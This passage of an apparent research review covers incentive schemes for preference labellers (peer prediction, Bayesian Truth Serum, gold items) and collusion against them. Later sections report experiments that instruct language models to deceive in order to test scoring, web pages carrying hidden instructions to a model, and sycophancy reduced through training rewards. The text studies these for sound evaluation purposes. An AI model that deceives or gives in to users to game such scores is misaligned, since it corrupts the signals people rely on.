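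Now suppose the buyer pays for the other labels with a cross-item score at the same $5 a point, hoping to get more out of the checks. A pool that follows a perfectly shared cue earns $2.50 on every unchecked comparison, while an honest pool earns 40 cents. For honesty to pay the pool as well as the cue does, the buyer now has to check 71% of the labels:

$$1.00\,p + 0.40\,(1-p) - 0.10 \;\ge\; 2.50\,(1-p)$$

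Under the flat rate, Ana's pay doesn't depend on Ben's answers, so she has nothing to gain by coordinating with him. The peer score is worse than the flat rate here because it pays labellers to stay with the cue, and the checks have to outweigh that payment.

Gao and colleagues proved this for a wide range of rules. Suppose that, without checks, following the cue is an equilibrium that pays everyone at least as well as honest reading would if reading took no effort. Adding peer prediction then never reduces the number of checks required. They showed that this condition holds for every universal rule they knew of, including Correlated Agreement and Witkowski and Parkes's three-person version of BTS, when everyone can see, without effort, a cue that is equally likely to point to each answer. The flat rate also gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes honesty each labeller's best choice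 whatever the others do. They report that a grading system of this kind worked well over three years in a large university class.

The result holds only if labellers can't tell which comparisons the buyer will check and the trusted reader judges by the standard the buyer wants. On a question of taste, a labeller with unusual preferences would lose money for reporting them.

Gao and colleagues also ignore the cost of the payments, because students earn marks rather than money. In the example, a labeller can lose $5 on one checked comparison. If the buyer promises that no labeller will ever owe money, this adds an average of about 50 cents per comparison to the ten cents for effort. The buyer could check only 1% of the labels and pay $50 a point for the same average cost, but then most of the pay for someone who labels 100 comparisons would depend on one of them.

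Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, reply that peer prediction can be worth having. They rate a peer-prediction rule by the share of labels a buyer would have to check to motivate people equally well, from 0 (no better than paying at random) to 1 (as good as checking every label). The rating depends on how much a labeller's average score rises when she tries a little harder, compared with how much the score varies by luck. They cite earlier simulations in which, once labellers were making a reasonable effort, the better peer-prediction rules did about as well as checking 20% of the labels.

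The two findings are compatible because they concern different threats. Xu and colleagues assume that people report what they saw, though they may have looked carelessly, and that nobody coordinates or follows a cue. A buyer who mainly fears individual carelessness can therefore use a peer score and buy fewer trusted labels, but a buyer who fears a shared cue may have to buy more.

Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and others that uses a few trusted labels to keep many labellers honest. The buyer arranges the labellers in layers and checks the top layer against the trusted labels. Labellers in the second layer are paid for agreeing with people in the top layer, who have good reason to be honest, and each lower layer is paid for agreeing with the one above it. A shared cue doesn't help a labeller whose peer is reading properly. The scheme relies on each labeller knowing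 her layer and believing that the layer above is honest.

### Choosing comparisons that can serve as gold items

A buyer who can't get trusted labels on demand can prepare gold items in advance. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that gold items should have a nearly certain answer and look like every other comparison. If careful readers would split evenly on an item, a wrong answer doesn't distinguish someone who read it from someone who guessed. If labellers can recognise the gold items, they can make an effort only on those.

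To find suitable items among unlabelled comparisons, they use an existing reward model. The model's two scores give an estimated probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first response, and the certainty of the comparison is

$$2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

A score gap of 1 gives a probability of 73% and a certainty of 0.46, while a gap of 4 gives 98% and 0.96. The buyer keeps the comparisons with the highest certainty and can ask an expert to remove the doubtful ones. On most of six public preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the comparisons in the most certain tenth.

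Liu and colleagues recommend between a few dozen and 100 gold items. Small sets are easier to attack, presumably because labellers who compare notes will notice the same items recurring. They also show that when labellers earn a bonus for passing, extra items do less to reduce the role of luck in who passes. If labellers always worked equally hard, that role would shrink very quickly as the buyer added items. But a labeller who knows that the test has become more reliable can relax until she is only just good enough, so the role of luck shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by about 58%.

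The selection method was tested with 90 people on Prolific. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold items. Everyone received a fixed payment, plus a bonus of half that amount for getting both gold items right. For 45 people, the gold items were ordinary comparisons for which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added sentence identifying the item as an attention check and specifying which response to select.

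| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven if both gold items were right | Accuracy on the other seven if at least one was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking items separated good labellers from bad ones somewhat better, as the theory predicts. The gap between good and bad labellers was four points wider on these items, which could easily be chance with 45 people in each group and seven comparisons per person. The instructions may also have affected the result, because at least one told people to select the more harmful response. A labeller who missed that sentence and correctly chose the safer response failed the check. The experiment didn't test whether either type of item made people work harder.

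Gold items chosen from the most certain comparisons may not catch labellers who rely on a shared cue. A chatbot will usually get those items right, and so may someone who just picks the longer response, if the reward model has learned to favour length. If the longer response is correct in 80% of the gold items, a labeller who always picks it scores 80%, close to the 85% expected of an honest labeller in the earlier example. The same labeller scores 50% if the buyer makes sure that the longer response is wrong in half of the items.

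The same approach can expose labellers who use chatbots, but the buyer needs comparisons that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. These are hard to find with a reward model, and finding them will probably require an expert. They will also become rarer as chatbots improve.

### Deciding who scores whom

The buyer also controls which labellers see which comparisons and whose answers set whose pay. Using this control costs little, but some of the usual precautions only hide information that a coalition doesn't need. For example, labellers who follow a cue in the text don't need to know who their peer is, because their peer reads the same text.

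| Measure | Coordination it breaks | Coordination that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pick peers at random and keep the pairing hidden | A deal between two friends to match each other | Any habit or instruction that much of the pool follows |
| Shuffle the comparisons and the two responses separately for each labeller | Plans such as "first response on the third comparison" | Cues in the responses themselves |
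| Make tiny differences between labellers' copies, such as an extra space | Scripts that turn the exact text into a number | Length, tone, a chatbot's choice, and scripts that ignore spaces |
| Enlarge the pool | A coalition that can't recruit more members | A habit shared by a fixed fraction of people |
| Draw peers from another vendor or region | Agreements inside one company, including ones that a manager enforces | Public cues, and agreements that span the companies |

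A larger pool of labellers can make collusion unprofitable for a closed group. Once about 14% of a labeller's peers follow a useless cue, she earns more under a cross-item score by following it too than by reading. In a pool of 50, each member of a group of ten friends has the other nine among her 49 possible peers, or about 18%, so following the group's cue earns her more. In a pool of 500, the other nine make up less than 2% of her peers, and she would earn more by reading. A larger pool doesn't help if a quarter of all labellers use the same chatbot, because their share stays the same as the pool grows.

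Drawing peers from another vendor can defeat a large coalition. Suppose 40% of the labellers at one company follow a private cue. Each averages 0.20 when scored against random colleagues, but zero when scored only against honest labellers at a second company. Under the second arrangement, honest labellers at the first company earn the full 0.08.

The drawback is that honest labellers in different regions may disagree. Suppose 70% of readers in one region and 60% in the other prefer the same response. An honest labeller scored against the other region averages 0.04 instead of 0.08. The buyer would have to double the rate per point to pay for the same effort, and labellers might start guessing what people in the other region like.

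The buyer can avoid that by using the second company only as a check on the first. In the example with a 40% coalition, two labellers at the first company match on 61% of shared comparisons, but labellers from different companies match on only 55%. The buyer needs roughly 550 shared comparisons of each type to tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence. Even then, the gap could have an innocent cause, such as a training session that only one company held.

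## What trials with people and with language models have found

No published trial appears to have paid preference labellers by surprise score and then measured whether they colluded or how good the resulting reward model was. The nearest evidence comes from surveys and games with volunteers, and from experiments that replace the labellers with language models. Most of the surveys gave people little chance to coordinate. In the language-model experiments, researchers could plant a coalition of known size, but models lack a human labeller's dislike of effort and desire for money.

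### Surveys that paid people by BTS

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013), Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names, scientific terms and similar items they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so any claim to recognise one was false. Most BTS studies have no such direct measure of false answers.

The surprise score penalised the false claims. Suppose that ten people in 100 claim to know a brand that doesn't exist. They forecast that 40% of the group will say the same, while the other 90 forecast 15%. The geometric mean of the forecasts is 16.5%, above the actual 10%, so "I recognise it" scores −0.50 and "I don't" scores +0.09.

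That result shows only that the score ranks true answers above false ones, which a researcher can check without paying anyone. Weaver and Prelec also found that paying people according to their BTS scores changed their answers. These people claimed to recognise fewer nonexistent items, even when nobody had explained the formula to them. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, add that Weaver and Prelec's participants became more truthful after feedback on their earnings.

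*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) used BTS in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists. The survey asked whether they had ever done any of ten things, from leaving some measurements out of a paper to making up data. The researchers promised to donate to a charity of each respondent's choice. They told one group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by BTS, and told the comparison group only that there would be a donation.

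Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% in the comparison group to 1.7% in the Bayesian truth serum (BTS) group. Admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction rose from 27% to 35%, while for some other practices the two groups barely differed. The increase was larger for practices that respondents thought harder to defend, which is what honest admissions would produce. But the survey had no answer key, so the conclusion that BTS made respondents more honest depends on assuming that more admissions meant more honesty. Respondents were also anonymous, with little chance to coordinate and no money of their own at stake.

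Coin flips don't require that assumption. A researcher can't see how one person's coin landed but knows that an honest group should report about half heads, so a large excess of the better-paid side shows that some people lied. Neville and Williams cite large experiments by Frank and colleagues (2017) that used coin flips and dice rolls, and describe the results as supporting BTS.

### A registered report that went the other way

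Neville and Williams's own study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the hypotheses and analysis before data collection. They recruited 877 people through Prolific and asked how much they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Each answer scored from 1 to 5, so totals ran from 10 to 50. Everyone also forecast how others would answer, so the effort of forecasting can't explain differences between the groups.

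The survey had two parts, and everyone earned £0.50 for each. The three groups differed in what else they could earn:

- 295 people received only the basic pay.
- 289 people read that an algorithm from MIT researchers would judge how truthful they were, and that the top half would earn another £0.50 for each part. Both bonuses came at the end.
- 293 people had the same offer but received any bonus for the first part before starting the second.

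The early payment was meant to build trust. When BTS failed in earlier studies, researchers often suspected that participants didn't believe in the method or the bonus.

Neville and Williams predicted that BTS would lead people to admit to more unpopular views, but the average total was lower with BTS (23.1) and with BTS plus the early payment (22.9) than with basic pay (25.0). The difference between basic pay and the two BTS groups was about a third of a standard deviation ($d = -0.36$, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to −0.22). The early payment made almost no difference ($d = -0.03$).

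One explanation is that BTS backfired. People who know an algorithm is checking their honesty may give the answer they think a researcher wants. A labeller could similarly choose the response she thinks the buyer would approve of.

Another possibility is that Neville and Williams misjudged which answers were honest. Someone might agree at first that younger people are usually more productive, then reconsider and disagree, in which case lower agreement would be a sign of more thought. The response times offer little support for this, since only one of the BTS groups took longer than the basic-pay group, and only in the first part. Answers to four of the ten statements differed clearly between the groups, with three moving toward the more acceptable view and one moving away from it.

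The offer therefore changed what people said, but the study can't establish whether they became less honest. It does show that a buyer can't count on a BTS bonus to make people more candid. Neville and Williams note that an earlier registered report that used philosophical questions (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) also failed to reproduce a positive result for BTS.

### The score or the message that honesty pays

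People in the BTS groups were told that the algorithm would reward truthfulness but not how it worked. Those who believed this would have had the same reason to be honest if the researchers had secretly picked the winners by lot, at least until the first bonuses arrived. The results may therefore reflect what participants were told rather than the scoring formula. John and colleagues' survey has the same limitation, because its comparison group was not told that truthfulness would affect the donation.

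When people don't know the formula, the score itself can affect their behaviour only through feedback. In Neville and Williams's early-payment group, people learned only whether they had finished in the top half. This is very little to learn from, and 24% of the group couldn't correctly say what share of people would get the bonus, compared with 4% of the other BTS group. Weaver and Prelec's finding about feedback on earnings is better evidence that people respond to the scores.

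A labeller with hundreds of comparisons could learn more from her scores. In the BTS example where 70% of careful readers prefer one response, reading earns about 0.14 of a point more per comparison than always answering A, but luck moves each score by about a third of a point. She would need to try each approach on nearly 50 comparisons before the difference stood out, so her behaviour in the first hour would mostly reflect what the buyer had told her.

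To separate the two effects, a researcher could give another group the same message and the same number of bonuses but award the bonuses at random. Any extra honesty in the group paid by BTS would then come from the score. This would mislead people, so many ethics boards and most employers would rightly be reluctant to approve it. A milder version would tell one group that honest work matters and pay them a flat rate.

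Lehmann concludes in his review that the evidence for these payment rules is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, since incentives can't work if people don't understand how their answers affect their pay. That seems right for a ten-question survey. In longer jobs, people who didn't understand the rule from the instructions may learn how it works from what they are paid, but they may also learn to collude.

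### A game in which players learned to coordinate

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they call the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In each round, players privately received one of two kinds of candy from a shared source, then reported which kind they had received. Each player's candy was therefore a clue to what the others had received. Some groups earned peer-prediction payments based on one another's reports, and others received fixed pay.

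A player who always reports the same candy might be following a plan or might just have received that candy several times. To tell these cases apart, the researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which uses a player's sequence of reports to estimate which strategy she is probably using and when she switches.

Players paid by peer prediction often settled on giving the same report whatever signal they had received, even when the payments made some of these strategies unattractive or removed them as equilibria. Under fixed pay, most players were consistently honest. Kong and colleagues suggest that having several equilibria may be part of the reason. The players did not need to agree in advance, because repeated rounds let them discover what worked.

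The result shows that strangers can find a collusive plan without help if they play together often enough and colluding pays. It doesn't show that fixed pay would produce better preference labels, because being honest in this game took no more effort than lying. The players already had the candy in front of them, but a labeller has to read two responses first, and fixed pay gives her no reason to do that.

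Feedback encouraged honesty in Weaver and Prelec's study, but repeated play led to coordination in the candy game. A buyer who wants honesty without coordination could change each labeller's peers often and report earnings for a whole batch instead of for each comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether that is enough.

The problem may also be smaller than the candy game suggests. Shnayder and colleagues cited another 2014 study in which people didn't seem to settle on uninformative answers. They also mentioned an on-campus experiment by Radanovic and others, but knew of no systematic study in large online courses, where many students grade one another.

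In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several peer-prediction rules on three million grades that edX students had given one another. They examined how much scores vary by chance, how much a student gains from effort, and what happens when students coordinate on an easy signal. Scores varied least under Correlated Agreement. The gain from effort was fairly small under every rule because graders often disagreed. No student was actually rewarded under these rules, so the simulation estimates the incentives but not how students would have responded to them.

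### Forecasts scored against other forecasters

Peer-based pay has done better when people forecast events. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and others (2021) in which 1,284 people recruited through Prolific made ten forecasts each. One group received no reward for accuracy, a second earned more for forecasts closer to the true outcome, and a third earned more for forecasts closer to those of a separate team with excellent track records. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first.

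The participants couldn't raise their pay by agreeing with one another, because the researchers compared them only with the expert team. The design is therefore similar to checking labels against a trusted reader. Lehmann points out that participants may have treated the experts' view as the truth and tried to match it. The study is good evidence for paying people to match a reference group they respect, but it doesn't test ordinary labellers who score one another.

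Atanasov and others (2025) likewise found that scoring people against their peers' combined forecast improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as scoring them against the outcome did. Court and others (2018) asked people to guess the box-office takings of Australian films and paid them for being close to the group's median guess. These guesses beat random ones but were much less accurate than guesses scored against real results. The two sets of questions were different, so Lehmann doesn't treat this as a fair comparison.

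| Trial | Pay that depended on other people's answers | Comparison condition | Result | Chance to coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec | BTS score | Pay that didn't depend on the score | Fewer false claims of recognition | Not part of the test |
| John and colleagues | Charity donation that depended on BTS | Charity donation with no such condition | More admissions, especially of serious practices | Very little |
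| Neville and Williams | £0.50 per part for the top half by BTS | Basic pay only | Fewer admissions, $d = -0.36$ | Very little |
| Gao, Mao and colleagues | Peer-prediction payments over repeated rounds | Fixed pay | Less honesty, with players settling on uninformative reports | Yes, through repeated play |
| Karger and others | Closeness to an expert team's forecasts | No reward for accuracy, or closeness to the outcome | More accurate than with no reward | Nothing to gain from it |

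### Planting deceivers among language models

With people, researchers can only wait for a coalition to form. With language models they can create one by changing the instructions. In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score models' written answers without an answer key. For each pair of models, called the source and the target, a separate "expert" model does the scoring:

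1. The expert estimates how probable the target's answer is, given only the question.
2. It reads the source's answer and makes the estimate again.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

This is close to Miller and colleagues' rule, except that the forecast comes from a language model instead of a common prior known to the buyer. If the source's answer raises the predicted probability of the target's answer from 50% to 58%, the source earns 0.15.

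Qiu and colleagues tested collusion with four copies of the model Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. They tried two experts, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 360 million. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its ability.

| Deceivers among the four | Who scored higher with the 7-billion expert | Who scored higher with the 360-million expert |
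|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest models | Honest models |
| 2 | Deceivers | Honest models |
| 3 | Deceivers | No clear winner across subjects |

With two on each side, every model has one ally and two opponents, so the deceivers can't have won by numbers alone. The deceptive answers must have been more useful to the larger expert for predicting the others. Qiu and colleagues think a weak expert depends more on the source's answer because it can't solve the problem alone, and that a misleading answer therefore harms its forecast more.

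Qiu and colleagues also asked what a single deceiver would have scored by becoming honest while the other three stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty earned a higher score overall even when the other three were deceiving. A group of deceivers would therefore keep deceiving only if someone controlled its members. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems don't cover collusion.

An expert's size doesn't reliably predict the results. In another test, researchers paired an honest copy of a model with a deceptive copy, and the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. The lowest and highest figures both came from experts with several billion parameters.

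How closely scores track accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. Across groups of mathematics questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80, but it was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging which of two poems is better is more like the humanities than mathematics. A preference label is also just one click, whereas the method scores written answers, typically of 300 to 1,000 words. A buyer could ask labellers to write reasons for each choice and score those, but labellers would probably have a chatbot write them.

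### Four sources that contradict everything

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, planted a coalition that followed an explicit rule. Their system decides which web pages a language model should use when it answers a question. It breaks a draft answer into claims, has a model judge whether each page supports or contradicts each claim, and gives every page a cross-item score. The system takes the claims from other pages so that a page's content can't determine which claims it is tested on. It drops any page that scores below 0.06 and rewrites the answer.

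For each question, the researchers generated four reliable pages, one correct but thin page, one page with a plausible falsehood and one with hidden instructions to the model. On 1,299 questions from the ClashEval dataset, the system's final answers were right 77% of the time. Keeping only claims that most pages supported gave 38%, and summarising everything gave 16%.

They then added four pages that contradicted every claim. A score based on majority agreement rewarded these pages and, as a side effect, ranked the page with hidden instructions above the truthful ones. The cross-item score still ranked the reliable pages highest and gave the four pages almost nothing, for the same reason that labellers who always answer A score poorly.

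The four colluding pages would have scored much higher if they had contradicted every claim that favours a certain company's rivals and supported all the others. Suppose this rule splits the claims evenly and is unrelated to their truth. Each page then earns 0.5 from each of the other three and zero from the original seven, an average of 0.15, which is well above the cut-off. Four flawless honest pages would also earn 0.5 from one another if half the claims were true. Jiang and colleagues rule out such collusion in their theory by assuming that two pages' stances are related only through whether the claim is true.

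### Four models that review code

Liu (2026), in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, tested instead whether the forecasts help a buyer choose the right answer. Four language models judged 871 code-review items and predicted one another's answers. The "surprisingly popular" rule and every version of BTS that Liu tried were each about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern.

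A loss of one percentage point on 871 items is about nine items. The reported p-values, between 0.0039 and 0.031, match an exact test in which a rule gets six to nine items wrong that the majority gets right, and corrects none of the majority's errors. The loss is therefore consistent but small. A buyer wouldn't notice it in a reward model, but would have paid for forecasts that didn't improve accuracy.

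Every BTS version did improve the panel's estimates of its own reliability, reducing calibration error by 21–32% compared with majority voting. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so a panel that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time is off by 20 points. Liu suggests using BTS to adjust confidence, not to replace the vote.

Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to the models' shared training data, which breaks BTS's assumption of independent judgements. Group size may also have contributed, since four voters give only a coarse measure of the share choosing each answer. None of the models was trying to cheat or earn money, so the test provides no evidence about incentives. It is relevant to a buyer whose labellers all use similar chatbots, since their labels would also reflect shared training data.

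### BTS as a training reward

The closest language-model analogue to a labeller who adjusts to her pay is a model in training. Mytsyk and colleagues used BTS scores as the reward when they trained models to stop giving in to users. Each prompt contained a true-or-false question and a user's stated opinion about the answer. The model produced 64 responses to each prompt, each with an answer and a forecast. Training then made responses with above-average scores more likely. The reward did not use the correct answers.

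The test used 100 new questions, asked with and without the user's opinion. For SmolLM3-3B, the main model, the opinion changed 23% of the answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by two points, well within the range of chance.

The user's opinion works as a shared signal because it is available to all 64 responses and points the same way whatever the truth is. Repeating the opinion stops earning extra points once the forecasts take it into account, as with a coalition whose size everyone knows.

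Until the forecasts catch up, following the user can score higher than honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore predicted that giving in would become more common early in training. This happened in four of the five runs that used BTS scores, but not in a run rewarded for correct answers. They caution that the rise could be noise, since they trained each version only once. Labellers who discover a new cue might go through the same stage, and a buyer would need to know when it ended to discard the labels from it.

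Mytsyk and colleagues also trained the same model with parts of BTS and with other rules:

| Reward in training | Change in answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS | −19 points | +13 points |
| Surprise score only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 points | +14 points |
| Robust BTS | +11 points | −13 points |
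| Robust BTS with a fixed budget | 0 points | −5 points |
| Correct answers | −18 points | +17 points |

(These figures come from a prompt that asks only for an answer. With the prompt used in BTS training, the surprise-only model gave the same answer to almost everything, so its answers stopped flipping for the wrong reason.)

The surprise score failed when nothing kept the forecasts accurate, as the theory predicts. The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on a response's own answer. The prompt told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward, and this may explain part of the success. If so, the effects of the message and the score were mixed together, as they were in the human surveys.

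Robust BTS, the three-person version by Witkowski and Parkes, has the stronger guarantee for small groups but didn't help. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that a reward works only if it pays more for rarer answers, as BTS and Peer Truth Serum do. They acknowledge that Robust BTS may instead have failed because it scores each response against only two others, which makes the scores much noisier. A buyer with three labels per comparison would face the same noise.

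The main result also depends on the model. Of the four other models the researchers trained, only Phi-3 clearly flipped fewer answers, and only on one of the two prompts. They had to choose its saved version by hand because later ones gave the same answer with and without the opinion. The other three models changed little, though at least one had less room to improve. All five kept their answers for longer in conversations where a user repeatedly disagreed, and the gains were clear for three.

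Training the model directly on examples with correct answers cut flips to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation BTS used. Mytsyk and colleagues recommend BTS when correct answers are scarce, and warn that it reinforces a model's existing beliefs, including mistaken ones.

### What carries over to paid labellers

The scores are calculated the same way for people and models. If four web pages that always disagree earn nothing under a cross-item score, so do four labellers who always answer A. A 7-billion-parameter expert that rewards two deceivers out of four would do so whether a person or a model had written their answers. Experiments with models are therefore a cheap way to find out which coalitions a rule would reward.

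Trials with language models are a poor guide to whether human labellers would form those coalitions. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, one pass through the 800 training questions produced more than 50,000 scored responses, and each score directly changed the model. A labeller sees far fewer scores and may ignore them. The 64 responses also came from one model, so they shared a prior. Labellers have different experiences, dislike reading long responses, and can talk to one another or leave.

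The human trials involved real money, but only the candy game gave participants both a way to coordinate and a reason to. None of the trials used long texts, so they didn't test whether a score makes people read more carefully. Lehmann calls for larger trials and for simpler rules that researchers can explain to participants.

A trial for preference labelling would have to assign whole pools of labellers to each kind of pay, because one person's earnings can depend on the rest of the pool. Some pools would earn a flat rate, some would earn a flat rate and receive a message about honest work, and others would receive the same message but be paid according to a surprise score or a cross-item score. The researchers could plant a shared cue by making one response in each pair visibly longer but no better, and pay a few labellers to follow it. They would then count how many of the other labellers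 followed the cue, and fit a reward model to each pool's labels to measure how often it scored the better response higher on comparisons with known answers.

Such a trial would need about 290 labellers for each kind of pay to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share who follow the cue. That is roughly the size of each of Neville and Williams's groups, but it assumes that labellers act independently. People in the same pool influence one another. With pools of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 between members, the number rises to about 840 people, or 42 pools, for each kind of pay.

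## Turning scores into pay, weights and exclusions

A buyer can use the scores to set each labeller's bonus, to give some labels more weight than others, or to choose who stays in the pool, and has to decide on the use before running a trial. A score accurate enough for setting small bonuses may be much too noisy for dismissing people.

### How large the bonus should be

The simplest scheme pays a base rate plus a bonus proportional to the score. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) uses the cross-item score this way and lets the buyer choose the constant that converts points into money. The constant has to be large enough for the bonus to make up for the effort of reading and to outweigh anything a labeller could gain elsewhere by lying.

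In the 0.7/0.3 example, a labeller who reverses her answer under BTS in an otherwise honest pool loses 0.287 points on average. At $1 a point, she does better by answering honestly unless lying is worth more than about 29 cents a label to her. If a company offered her $5 a label to favour its product, the buyer would have to pay more than $17.42 a point to outweigh the bribe. At that rate, an honest labeller outvoted 70 to 30 loses about $7.50 on her surprise score for that comparison. Under the cross-item score, reversing an answer loses her only 0.16 points, so the buyer would have to pay $31.25 a point to match the same bribe.

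A larger bonus helps only if the score favours honest labellers. Suppose most careful readers prefer B and a hidden coalition answers A, with everyone forecasting from their own reading. The table shows how much more or less a coalition member earns from the surprise score by answering A instead of B:

| Share of the pool in the coalition | At $1 a point | At $10 a point |
|---|---|---|
| One person in a very large pool | −$0.72 | −$7.18 |
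| 10% | −$0.40 | −$4.03 |
| 40% | +$0.45 | +$4.52 |

(The lone liar loses more here than the 29 cents above because that figure averages over both kinds of comparison, and answering A pays on the other kind.) Once the coalition exceeds 24% of the pool, its members earn more by colluding, and a higher rate increases that gain. A buyer who suspects a coalition should check whether colluders or honest labellers score higher before raising the bonus.

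### How many labels a score needs

An honest labeller averages 0.08 under the cross-item score in the same example. If the buyer sets each penalty from one randomly chosen label per person, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.70, almost nine times the average. For her expected average to stand two standard errors above the zero that random clicking earns, she needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.70}{0.08}\right)^2 \approx 310$$

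scored comparisons. Averaging the penalty over many other labels cuts this to the 150 or so given earlier. Scoring her against two peers on each comparison instead of one cuts it to about 90. Neither change requires more labels if the buyer already collects three per comparison.

Even 310 comparisons are too few for decisions about individuals under the noisier version. If the buyer sets the cutoff at 0.04, halfway between the two averages, about 16% of honest labellers score below it and 16% of random clickers score above it. Reducing both errors to about 2.5% takes four times as many comparisons, or roughly 1,240.

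Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that people care more about whether a payment was fair for the work they did than whether it would have been fair on average. In grading, for example, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They use "measurement integrity" to mean how well payments track the quality of each person's reports.

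One study simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' submissions per assignment, then compared each student's total reward with the errors in their grades. A simple rule that pays graders for being close to the average of the four grades did best, and with enough assignments its payments tracked the errors almost perfectly. Most peer-prediction rules did much worse, including Peer Truth Serum and a version of Correlated Agreement. Real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course were noisier but produced the same top five rules.

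The simple rule was also easy to exploit. A second simulation measured how far one more student would rise in the rankings by joining 10 to 90 of 100 graders in a dishonest strategy. Under the simple rule, a student could rise by shifting every grade toward the expected average, however many others did the same. The best compromise added a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability to a cross-item rule. One version generally tracked quality better than plain agreement did, and none of the strategies tested raised a student's rank under it.

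A buyer of preference labels could try something similar, but a choice between two responses contains much less information than a grade out of ten. Burrell and Schoenebeck also left to later work the problem of signals that graders can pick up with little effort, so their preferred rule may reward graders who all react to spelling mistakes.

### Contracts for preference labellers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how to check preference labellers and what to pay them after the check. In their model, a labeller reads a share $\eta$ of her comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The buyer can't see $\eta$ but can compare some of her labels with an expert's. Each matches with probability

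$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the two people's preferences agree. In the 0.7/0.3 example, with an expert who reads like everybody else, $c$ is only 0.16. A fully careful labeller matches the expert 58% of the time, and one who reads 80% of her comparisons matches 56.4% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 3,800 checks.

The real datasets they examined were less extreme. On three of the four, even an ideal expert who knows how the whole population would split on every comparison had to check 100 to 500 labels to reduce the risk of misjudging a labeller to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. For a labeller who produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert might have to redo a few hundred. Liu and colleagues point out that the buyer could then hire experts to do the labelling.

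They suggest showing each labeller some comparisons twice and counting how often she gives the same answer. The formula stays the same, but $c$ is now close to 1, because a careful person usually agrees with herself. If $c$ is 0.98, a fully careful labeller repeats her answer 99% of the time, and one who reads 80% of her comparisons does so 89% of the time. Fifty repeated comparisons are usually enough to detect this difference.

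The amount that one check reveals about $\eta$, called its Fisher information, is

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, this comes to 0.026 for the expert check and 2.49 for the repeated comparison, so the repeated comparison is worth about 96 expert checks.

Repeating comparisons is a good way to detect labellers who flip coins, but it doesn't detect most coalitions. Labellers who agree to always pick the longer response will give the same answer each time, so they will look slightly more careful than honest labellers. The test also works only if labellers don't recognise the repeats.

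### Proportional pay or a bonus for passing

A buyer can pay in proportion to the share of checks passed, or offer a fixed bonus to anyone who passes enough of them. Liu and colleagues compare each scheme with an ideal in which the buyer sees $\eta$ directly. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/(\mathcal{I}n)$ under proportional pay and $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{I}n\log n}$ under a fixed bonus, where $n$ is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 400 removes three quarters of the shortfall under proportional pay and a little over half under a fixed bonus.

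The shortfall exists because labellers dislike risk and want compensation for it. If a labeller cares only about her average pay, proportional pay reaches the ideal however few checks there are. To set this pay, the buyer multiplies the pass rate by $2/c$ times the cost of reading one more comparison. If reading a comparison takes ten cents' worth of effort, the multiplier is $1.25 a comparison for checks against the expert and about 20 cents for repeated comparisons. The $1.25 is the same rate per point as under the cross-item score.

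Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that a fixed bonus can be cheaper than pay proportional to scores. They assume that labellers don't mind risk and that the buyer can never pay anyone less than zero. Proportional pay is then expensive when scores are noisy, because the buyer has to raise everyone's pay to keep the unluckiest labeller's from falling below zero.

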